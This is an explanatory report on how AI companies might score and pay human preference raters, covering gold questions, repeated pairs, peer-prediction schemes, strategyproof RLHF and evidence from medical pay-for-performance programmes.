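Before a company can pay extra for careful labels, it has to recognise them. It can compare a rater's labels with an expert's, hide gold questions among the ordinary items, or show the rater the same pair twice. Each check gives the rater a score, which the company can tie to pay. But the score can overstate or understate how careful the rater was.

### Comparing a rater with an expert

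An expert relabels some of a rater's items, and the company counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues work out how often to expect agreement if the rater considers a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. The probability is

(1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ ("c-bar") measures how far the expert shares the tastes of careful raters. For a single pair of responses it is

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

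where p is the probability that a careful rater chooses response 1 and pₑ is the probability that the expert does. The bar means an average over all pairs. If p is 75% and pₑ is 80%, c is 0.3.

When c̄ is 0.3, a rater who considers every item agrees with the expert only 65% of the time, because careful people often differ. A rater who considers 80% of items agrees 62% of the time. To tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error each way, the company would need about 2,800 expert labels per rater. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a rater labels 1,000 items a week, so labelling that many would take nearly three weeks. They point out that a company that could afford so much checking might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

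Liu and colleagues also estimated the minimum number of checks for four public datasets, generously assuming that the checker knows what share of people would prefer each response. Three datasets needed 100 to 500 items per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

### Hiding questions with known answers

Gold questions use only pairs with a clear winner. If every careful person would choose the same response, c is 1, and a fully careful rater gets every gold question right. A rater who considers 80% of items and guesses on the rest gets 90% right on average. That rater has less than a 5% chance of answering all 29 of 29 gold questions correctly, so 29 gold questions can replace 2,800 ordinary comparisons with an expert.

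In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues suggest finding these questions by using an existing reward model to select the pairs of responses for which it predicts people's preference most confidently. Human experts then remove any unsuitable pairs. Liu and colleagues tried this on six public datasets, selecting the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions. In most of the datasets, more than 90% of these predictions matched the recorded labels.

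This method could pass on a reward model's existing bias. A model that favours longer responses will be most certain about pairs in which the better response is also the longer one, so the gold answer would usually be the longer response. The company would have to add questions in which the shorter response is better to catch raters who always pick the longer one.

Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred gold questions. They warn that raters can attack the system if there are too few, and they cite research by Checco and colleagues on how raters can defeat gold questions by working together.

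### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a pair requires neither an expert nor a known answer. A rater who flips a coin gives the same label twice half the time. A careful rater usually repeats their choice but sometimes changes their mind, and Liu and colleagues write the probability of this as δ/2. The probability that the two labels agree is then

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a rater who considers every item agrees with their own earlier label 95% of the time, and one who considers 80% of items does so 86% of the time. The company can tell them apart with about 110 repeated pairs. The formula treats a rater as either careful both times or careless both times on a given item. If raters decided afresh at each showing whether to be careful, the second rater would agree with themselves only 79% of the time and be easier to detect.

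The table adds a rater who always picks the longer response, under the assumption that the expert's choice and the gold answer are each the longer response half the time.

| Rater | Agreement with an expert | Gold questions right | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers every item | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Considers 80% of items and flips a coin on the rest | 62% | 90% | 86% |
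| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The rater who never reads the responses is more consistent than the careful one. If pay depended on consistency, this rater would earn the most, and others would have a reason to stop reading too. Comparing raters with an expert does not reliably fix this, because an expert who chose the longer response in 65% of pairs would agree with both raters equally often. Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and copy their earlier answer.

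Careful raters can fail the test too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. According to the paper, this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. If δ were 0.4 for such judgements, a rater who considered every item would agree with themselves only 80% of the time. A company that set an 86% pass mark for all its projects would penalise careful raters for working on the hardest questions.

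### A bonus or a sliding scale?

Once a company has scored a rater, it must decide how to turn the score into pay. Liu and colleagues compare a threshold contract, which pays a fixed bonus to raters whose score reaches a set level, with a linear contract, which raises pay steadily with the score. They measure both against an ideal case in which the company can see η directly and pay for exactly the care it wants.

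Real contracts fall short of this ideal because scores depend partly on luck. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay raters more on average to make up for the risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear contract could reach the ideal with a single check.

The risk to a rater's pay depends on the quality of the check. Suppose considering one more item in every hundred takes effort that a rater values at 20 cents a week. With repeated pairs, this extra care raises the rater's expected score by 0.45 percentage points, so a linear contract has to pay about 44 cents per point to make it worthwhile. With an expert, the score rises by only 0.15 points, so the contract has to pay $1.33 per point. If the company makes 100 checks, luck typically moves a careful rater's weekly pay by about $1 with repeated pairs and about $6 with an expert.

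More checks reduce the role of luck. With n checks, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under a threshold contract. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to 25% of its original size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a threshold contract.

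The threshold contract improves more slowly because raters can ease off once they are likely to pass. Such a contract might pay a rater a $50 bonus for giving the same label both times on at least 360 of 400 repeated pairs.

| Share of items the rater considers | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% |
| 100% | Almost 100% |

Going from 90% to 95% adds about $15 to the rater's expected pay, while going from 95% to 100% adds less than $1. If each further percentage point still takes effort the rater values at 20 cents, the rater does best by stopping at around 97%.

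The pass mark of 90% agreement corresponds to considering about 89% of items. If the company made 4,000 checks with the same pass mark and bonus, luck would matter less, and the rater could safely drop to about 92%. More checking would therefore make the rater less careful unless the company also raised the pass mark. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a result by Frick and colleagues, who assumed workers could choose only from a fixed set of effort levels. Workers in that model cannot ease off slightly, and the shortfall under a threshold contract shrinks exponentially.

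Linear contracts are not always better than threshold contracts. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on gold questions that a threshold gives the company clearer control over the resulting effort. A bonus for passing is also easier to explain.

### An experiment with gold questions

Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each rater chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. The researchers promised a bonus worth half the base payment to anyone who got both checks right, and warned raters that the checks looked like the other pairs.

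For 45 of the raters, the checks were real gold questions. Those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the seven ordinary items, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. The other 45 raters saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Here, those who passed were correct on 90.3% of the ordinary items, and those who failed were correct on 83.3%.

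The results show that gold questions can sort raters, which helps a company decide whose labels to keep. But the researchers offered the bonus to all 90 raters, so the results don't show whether it made anyone more careful. People who would have been careful anyway were more likely to pass the checks and to get the ordinary items right. To measure the bonus's effect on effort, the researchers would have needed a randomly chosen group without it.

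Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold questions distinguish good raters better than instructed checks do. This is plausible, since an instruction in the text is easy to spot, but the evidence is weak. Raters who passed the real gold questions scored 11.1 points higher than those who failed them, compared with 7.0 points for the instructed checks. Each rater had only seven ordinary items, so one mistake changed a rater's score by 14 points, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

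Two gold questions are also too few to judge an individual. A rater who flipped a coin on everything would pass both 25% of the time, and one who considered 80% of items and guessed on the rest would pass both 81% of the time. The researchers chose ordinary items that also had fairly clear answers, so that they could measure accuracy. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about close calls.

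### When bonuses improve crowd work

Better evidence about effort comes from randomised experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues added 20 spelling mistakes to an article and asked 1,000 workers to find mistakes in it. All the workers could earn a base payment of 50 cents, and some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who weren't.

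Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes, whereas Mason and Watts had found no benefit from higher pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that their workers feared rejection, because buyers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, and that higher pay gave them more to lose. In support of this, workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one. The conditional bonus was still better value, at an average total cost of 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional payment.

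The size of the bonus and the difficulty of earning it also mattered. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Asking workers to match 75% of what others had found improved their work, but asking for 100% did not significantly improve it, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Shaw and colleagues had found little benefit from bonuses, but had offered only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But their smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and they had no comparison group without a bonus.

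Bonuses improved the work of people looking for differences between pairs of images, and by more than paying the same amount unconditionally. They made no significant difference to people copying out handwriting or transcribing short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. The handwriting was so easy that workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. People got only about 75% right in the recordings, but trying harder apparently didn't help them understand what was said.

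Ho and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the proofreading and image tasks did better, while those who spent longer on the handwriting and recording tasks did not. They therefore recommend a small trial with flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who take longer do better work. The advice rests on only four tasks, but an AI company could easily follow it. Raters comparing two explanations of tax law can probably find more errors by taking longer, but another ten minutes may make little difference when they compare two condolence letters.

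In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on work closer to that of today's raters. They asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and analysed 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker's confidence was low. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Raters offered the bonus were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a separate group not offered it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

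On the sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without. This difference barely reached statistical significance and was one of several comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that the bonus helped with difficult items. The 80% target may also have been too high to motivate people who typically got about two-thirds of the items right.

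Jain and colleagues also offered the bonus to raters who could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The bonus did not appear to make these raters less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy might therefore do little to stop raters from trusting a chatbot's mistaken verdicts when labeling preferences.

### What the checks leave out

A bonus that improves the work a company checks can harm the work it does not check. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis, this happens when the measured and unmeasured parts of a job compete for the worker's time and attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the unmeasured parts matter enough, a flat wage can be better than a bonus.

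In a large experiment, *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* found that performance pay strongly increased the amount of work people did. For raters, a bonus tied to gold questions could also reduce the effort they spend on close comparisons. A gold question needs a clear answer, so a rater who sees no obvious winner in a pair can be fairly sure that it is not a gold question. Thinking about it for longer takes time and is unlikely to affect the bonus.

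A bonus for gold questions can raise a rater's score on them while making the rater's labels on close calls worse. Suppose a rater on flat pay considers 80% of all items and flips a coin on the rest. After the company introduces the bonus, the rater considers every clear item, including all the gold questions, but only 40% of the close calls. The rater's score on gold questions rises from 90% to 100%. But on a pair where 60% of careful raters would choose the better response, the rater's chance of choosing it falls from 58% to 54%. If the rater picks the longer response instead of flipping a coin, and the better response is longer only one time in ten, the chance falls from 50% to 30%.

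Adding repeated pairs would not solve this. A rater could look for an obvious error in either response and, finding none, pick the longer one. This rater would answer every gold question correctly and always agree with their own earlier labels, but their labels on close calls would depend only on length. An expert would struggle to catch this rater, because even careful people often disagree on close calls.

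No published experiment has measured whether raters shift their effort in this way. A company could test for it by offering the gold-question bonus to a random half of its raters, then comparing how long each half spends on close calls and how often each half picks the longer response.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that some people do the parts an employer can measure and others do the rest. An AI company could pay bonuses to raters who check facts or test computer programs, and a flat hourly rate, with no time limit per item, to those who judge tone or tact. The second group would have little financial reason to hurry, but the company would struggle to tell how carefully they worked.

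## Can raters be paid to be truthful when no answer can be checked?

In theory, a company can pay for truthful labels without knowing any right answers, by comparing what different raters report. How it should pay depends on what the raters want. Raters who do not care how the model turns out may still save effort or guess what others will say. Other raters may want to sway the model. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people who care about the final decision have an additional reason to misreport, so getting truthful reports from them requires different methods.

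### Rewarding a prediction instead of agreement

The simplest scheme pays two raters for giving the same answer. In a game that von Ahn and Dabbish created in 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. The game was a cheap source of image labels, but Lehmann notes that a player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to write "lynx". A rater with specialist knowledge or an unusual opinion has the same reason to hide it.

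*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a payment called peer prediction that removes this reason to conform. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of the people who try it and a poor one satisfies 45%, so 65% of people are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied customer suspects the product is poor, but still thinks the next person has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If a website paid customers for agreeing with the next person's report, this customer would expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

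Under peer prediction, the website turns each report into a forecast of another rater's report. "Satisfied" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 71% chance of being satisfied, and "dissatisfied" becomes a forecast of 54%. The website pays the first rater more when the other rater's actual report was more probable under the forecast. One suitable payment is $2 plus the natural logarithm of that probability.

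| | Other rater reports "satisfied" | Other rater reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "satisfied" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| Rater reports "dissatisfied" | $1.38 | $1.23 |

If the other rater is honest, a dissatisfied customer earns an average of $1.31 by saying so and about $1.25 by claiming to be satisfied. A satisfied customer also does better by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

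The reward for effort is smaller. Someone who never tried the product and always reported "satisfied" would earn about $1.34, compared with $1.37 for an honest customer. Miller and colleagues point out that the website can scale up the payments to make the effort worthwhile. If trying the product took effort worth 50 cents, the website would have to multiply the payments by more than 20. The gap between the highest and lowest payments would then grow from 90 cents to over $18.

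### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

To set these payments, the website has to know all the probabilities in advance. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people collectively predicted.

Suppose the product in the example is in fact poor, so only 45% of people are satisfied. The satisfied people predict that 71% will be satisfied, and the dissatisfied people predict 54%. The method combines these predictions with a geometric average, which comes to about 61% for "satisfied" and 37.5% for "dissatisfied". The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

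- "dissatisfied": ln(55 / 37.5) = 0.38
- "satisfied": ln(45 / 61) = −0.30

A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Customers do not know that the product is poor, but a dissatisfied customer has reason to suspect it. Allowing for the chance that the product is good, this customer's expected score is 0.15 for answering honestly and −0.19 for claiming to be satisfied. An honest answer can therefore earn a higher score even for people who think they are in the minority.

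The original truth serum needs a large number of raters, but Nvidia collected only three to five judgments on each pair of responses. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people. Most still require raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own, which would add work to every item.

### A payment designed for comparisons

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for preference labels that needs only one comparison from each rater. Suppose Ana compares responses A and B, Ben compares B and C, and Cleo compares A and C. Ana earns $1 if Ben agrees with her about B, meaning that both chose it or both rejected it. She loses $1 if Cleo disagrees with her about A. The company can add a fixed sum so that Ana never owes money.

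If Ana prefers A to B, she has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. For example, suppose every quality ranking of the three responses is equally likely. Raters pick the better of two adjacent responses in the ranking 70% of the time, and the best over the worst 85% of the time. If Ana reports her preference for A, Ben agrees with her about B 57% of the time and Cleo disagrees with her about A 43% of the time. On average, she earns 13 cents by reporting truthfully, loses 13 cents by reversing her answer, and earns nothing by flipping a coin.

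Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters behave alike, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority preferring A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model has this property.

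The proof also assumes that raters have similar tastes, so that it does not matter who compares which pair. Chen and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for the quality of AI responses but not for political opinions. If Ben and Cleo were in the opposite political camp from Ana, she might earn more by misreporting.

Researchers tested the scheme by calculating what it would have paid 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% for random answers. The 249 were women of similar age and background who had taken their time over the ranking, which made the scheme's assumptions more likely to hold. The scheme also worked in further tests with less similar people. But nobody in the dataset was paid this way, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the money.

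### When everyone uses the same shortcut

The scheme can fail if all the raters pick the longer response. Suppose A is longer than B, and C is equally likely to be the longest, the middle or the shortest of the three. C is longer than B two times in three and longer than A one time in three. On average, Ana earns 33 cents by choosing A, two and a half times what she would earn if everyone read carefully. She would lose an average of 33 cents by choosing B, so she has no reason to stop choosing by length.

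This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only raters whose reports depend on their own judgement and chance, not on a cue everyone can see. Chen and colleagues show that their payment is closely related to a test of whether three comparisons form a consistent ranking, and rankings by length are always consistent.

Peer prediction has a similar weakness. If everybody in the product example reports "satisfied", each person earns $1.66, compared with an average of $1.37 for reporting honestly. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the honest equilibrium is typically not the best paid. Raters might arrive at a shortcut without ever discussing it, because length is easy to see and a vendor's training may already have taught them to favour detailed answers.

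### What people did when researchers paid them this way

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction with a Halloween game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house, whose type nobody knew, and then told a clown which sweet they had. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. The clown could not check the players' claims and paid them by comparing what they said. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, and each person received $1 plus their average reward.

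| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward for coordinating | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 if all claim M&M's | 46% | 5% or fewer |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 if all make the same claim | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 if all make the same claim | Under 2% | None |

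The last two rules made coordination difficult or unprofitable, but they did not make players honest. Under rule 3, more than half the players adopted a strategy close to random. A separate group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

The game favoured flat pay, because reporting the sweet honestly took no effort. Players could also see a summary of earlier claims, which helped them coordinate, and the instructions allowed false claims. Raters who never see one another's labels would find it harder to coordinate deliberately.

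In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, accuracy did take effort. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could get a clue by doing an extra unpaid task. Those whose reward depended on other participants' answers did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those paid for picking the right box. Paying people based on their peers' answers can therefore increase effort. In a related study, though, a very similar scheme made no difference to how truthfully people reported.

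Most tests of the truth serum examine the effect of telling participants that truthful answers will earn the most. Researchers usually tell them only this because the method is hard to explain. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. Those who had received the message about truthful answers said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. But the message may be untrue, since honesty earns the most only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold. A vendor that relied on it with the same raters for months could lose their trust.

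Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in practice. Occasional checks by an expert may be a better use of money. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that a simple rule can give stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using fewer checks. The rule sometimes pays raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them a fixed amount.

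Suppose an expert relabels one item in 20, chosen at random, and raters get a $10 bonus each time they agree with the expert. A careful rater agrees 65% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a rater who flips coins agrees 50% of the time. The careful rater therefore earns an average of 7.5 cents more per item, whatever the other raters do. Unlike gold questions, these checks can include close calls, but they still reward raters for matching the expert's taste, including any preference for longer answers.

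### How exaggeration can pay

Payments designed for raters who don't care what the model learns may do little to restrain one who wants it to adopt a particular view. Suppose three raters each label many comparisons between candid and flattering responses, and one reward model is trained on all the labels. Two raters prefer the candid response in 60% of comparisons, and the third prefers it in 40%. If all three label honestly, candid responses get 53% of the labels and the higher reward. But if the third rater always chooses flattery, the candid share falls to 40% and flattering responses get the higher reward.

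An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that when people have different preferences, training on their comparisons can act like a Borda count. In this type of election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they quite like that rival.

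Learning a separate reward for each rater and adding the rewards together does not solve the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad. The argument is roughly as follows for three raters. Two of them each value response A at 5 and response B at 0. The third values A at 0 and B at 0.1, because B has a trace of a political slant that this rater likes. B also has a lot of decorative formatting, which none of the raters cares about. If the third rater labels as if they valued formatting extremely highly, the method can infer that B is worth slightly more than 10 to them. It then chooses B, and the true total value falls from 10 to 0.1.

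### Charging for influence

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. One way to make a rule strategyproof is to charge each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. Economists call these charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments.

Suppose one person would pay $3 for a model that gives response B, and two others would each pay $2 for one that gives A. If all three are honest, A wins by $4 to $3. The first person could make B win by claiming it is worth $5, but would then owe the $4 that the others lose. Since B is worth only $3 to that person, exaggerating would leave them $1 worse off.

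Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several papers that design payments to make raters honest, often by extending this idea to RLHF. They include a 2024 paper by Haoran Sun and colleagues on fine-tuning a language model with several reward models, and one by Soumalias and colleagues that applies the approach to online advertising. Advertisers already pay for influence, but charging raters would be strange because they work to earn money. In the example, each of the two people who prefer A would owe $1 even when everyone is honest, because B would have won without that person. A company could offset such charges by paying raters a fixed fee. But the people willing to pay the most would still determine what the model learns, and a rich person who sincerely valued B at $5 could buy the result.

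### Limiting influence without payments

A company can also reward raters with influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan (2024) that takes a weighted average of feedback from raters who respond one after another, identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts the weights to encourage honesty. In the three-rater example, the rater who always chose flattery would no longer determine the result once their share of the total weight fell below a sixth. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method relies on raters wanting to influence the estimated reward, when they are more likely to care about how the finished model behaves. Accuracy is also hard to define when raters disagree about taste.

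Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider "often impractical", and use a median instead. Suppose three raters' labels imply that they value formality at −1, 2 and 3. The average is 1.3 and the median is 2. If the first rater exaggerates and the −1 becomes −10, the median stays at 2, but the average falls to −1.7, so a model trained on the average would avoid formality.

Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values every feature of a response, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that scores best after a pessimistic allowance for errors in the estimates. Because of these errors, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels would halve it. Nvidia's 20 to 30 labels per rater would probably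 be too few for a reward with many features.

The guarantee also requires that the model can change each feature without changing the others. Real features overlap, as length and confidence did when researchers penalised long responses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without some such restriction, any strategyproof RLHF method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if an election has at least three possible winners, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Rules that use chance are slightly more flexible, but the same limit applies to them.

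For example, suppose each of three raters values a different response at 1, a shared compromise at 0.99, and the other two responses at 0. The compromise has a total value of 2.97, but a rule that follows one rater achieves only 1. With 100 raters who disagreed in the same way, the rule would achieve about 1% of the best total. This is a worst case, and the loss would be much smaller if raters mostly agreed.

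### Paid raters and volunteers

Paid raters are mostly indifferent to how the model turns out. They often do not know whose model they are training, and one person among the more than 6,400 who labelled Nvidia's data could hardly have changed the result. The main risks are that they save effort or choose what they expect others to choose. A small panel of experts is more exposed to manipulation. If nine out of ten lawyers labelling legal answers choose the better response 55% of the time, and the tenth always chooses the worse one, the better response gets only 49.5% of the votes.

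Volunteers can stop when they lose interest, so those who continue may be more likely to care about the result. A Chatbot Arena voter who recognises the style of a favourite company's model can vote for it every time, and someone with strong political views can click thumbs-down on every answer that offends them. A website that does not pay its voters cannot easily use a bonus to discourage this. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could award points or status instead, but a committed partisan may not value them. Limiting each person's influence, for example by using a median, is more promising, but a median offers little protection if one person can open many accounts.

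Neither Lehmann nor Kleine Buening and colleagues mention any AI company that uses these schemes to train a commercial model. Most of the applications in Lehmann's review are experiments and surveys, and one is a peer-grading scheme in a university class. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists research projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. But companies do use agreement between raters to filter labels, as Nvidia's team did. If a vendor also ties pay or future work to agreement, its raters have the same reason to conform as the player who writes "lynx".

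## What did paying for quality achieve in medicine?

Most schemes for rewarding careful or truthful labels have not been tested outside experiments, but medicine has long tried to correct one payment incentive with another. Since the early 2000s, governments and insurers have tied part of doctors' and hospitals' income to measured quality, which is called pay for performance. These programmes often improved the rewarded measures for a year or two, but researchers have found little evidence that they saved lives. Mixed payment, disclosure to colleagues and audits with fines have looked more promising in laboratory experiments, although some participants found ways around the audits.

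### Points for family doctors

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which gave family doctors' practices points for performance on more than 150 indicators. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, a point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second, when an average practice could earn up to £68,750 for clinical care. The framework initially provided 20% to 25% of practices' income, an unusually large share for such a programme.

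*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the framework and combined data from 11 of them. It compared each indicator with the level it would have reached if its earlier trend had continued. The table gives the median differences in percentage points.

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
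|---|---|---|
| All rewarded indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Rewarded tasks that rarely fit into an ordinary appointment, such as eye screening for diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Rewarded results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Indicators that never carried a reward | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Indicators that lost their reward | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The rewards had their largest effects on tasks that a practice could organise and record, and on indicators where practices had been doing badly. After three years, most of the gain over the earlier trend had disappeared. This comparison may slightly understate the programme's effect, because care was already improving in 2004 and some indicators had little room left to rise.

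*History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a study by Serumaga and colleagues, who followed 400,000 patients for seven years and found that the framework had no detectable effect on care for high blood pressure. The share of patients starting treatment was rising slightly before the framework began and continued to rise afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the payments with the existing trend.

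Practices could also earn points without treating anyone better. If a doctor did not record a patient's blood pressure, the framework counted the patient as having missed the target, so better record-keeping raised the score. Some practices apparently went further, because the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of the year, and were at the payment target.

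The decline in unrewarded care was small, and the evidence for it comes from a single study of 19 indicators. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care. Ho and colleagues think unrewarded work was probably neglected more widely than these measures show. But doctors also gave more advice on quitting smoking to some patients for whom they earned no reward.

The effect on patients' health is uncertain. For the conditions the framework covered, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year. But other policies changed in the same period, and deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

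Earlier international reviews, which Ho and colleagues summarise, similarly found that the benefits of pay for performance were inconsistent, mostly short-term and mostly limited to the process of care. Studies with weaker designs tended to find larger benefits.

### What happened when the money stopped

Scotland withdrew the framework's payments in 2016, while England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators. After a year, recorded quality in Scotland had fallen relative to England on 12 of them, and after three years it was still lower on 10. Recorded performance on two of the more complex tasks fell by over 20 percentage points, and on blood pressure control by 10 to 20.

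Some of the fall probably occurred because doctors still provided the care but stopped recording it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may also have weakened doctors' motivation to maintain quality. Where they could compare the same or similar indicators, introducing a reward raised scores by a median of 1.4 points after three years, and removing one lowered them by 3.9.

A company that pays raters a bonus for careful labels and later drops it could therefore end up with less careful labels than it had before the bonus. The comparison with medicine is only suggestive, because doctors' record-keeping can get much worse without any change in care, whereas labeling is the work raters are hired to do.

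Some newer payments in England reward practices for taking part in quality-improvement programmes rather than for meeting narrow targets. The closest equivalent for raters might be paid time to discuss difficult items with colleagues. That would at least address the poor training that most of the surveyed US data workers reported.

### Hospitals and deaths

The largest early hospital programme in the United States was Medicare's Premier demonstration. *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012), from the Harvard School of Public Health, describes a comparison of 252 participating hospitals with others between 2004 and 2009, covering more than 6 million patients. The programme had no effect on the share of patients who died within 30 days, even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where it rewarded lower death rates. The worst hospitals, which had the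 most to gain, improved no more than similar hospitals outside the programme. One of the researchers, Arnold Epstein, blamed small payments and a focus on other measures.

Medicare then made larger sums depend on quality. One programme, begun in 2012, cuts hospitals' Medicare revenue by up to 3% if too many patients return soon after discharge. Another withholds 2% of payments for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to quality scores. A third, begun in 2014, takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on preventable harm. In 2019 penalties under the three programmes totalled $956 million.

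*Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs on quality* (Waters, Burns and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 states from 2007 to 2016 and found no consistent improvement in either rewarded or unrewarded measures. Of 13 patient safety measures, five improved relative to their earlier trends, five got worse and three did not change significantly. Several death rates that had been falling began to rise. Among heart failure patients, for example, deaths per 1,000 fell by 2.6 in the year before the government announced the rewards and rose by 0.5 in the year after they took effect.

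Death rates followed much the same course among patients whom Medicare did not cover, so these figures do not show that the programmes caused any deaths. But the programmes produced no visible benefit to justify their cost. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* summarises a study of 4,267 hospitals by Figueroa and colleagues, which also found that death rates fell equally fast at hospitals inside and outside the second programme.

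An English hospital programme introduced in 2008 did better at first. According to *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England*, deaths from the conditions it covered fell during its first 18 months, but the reduction had not lasted at 42 months. A vendor that tried a bonus for a few weeks could easily mistake a similar early gain for a permanent one.

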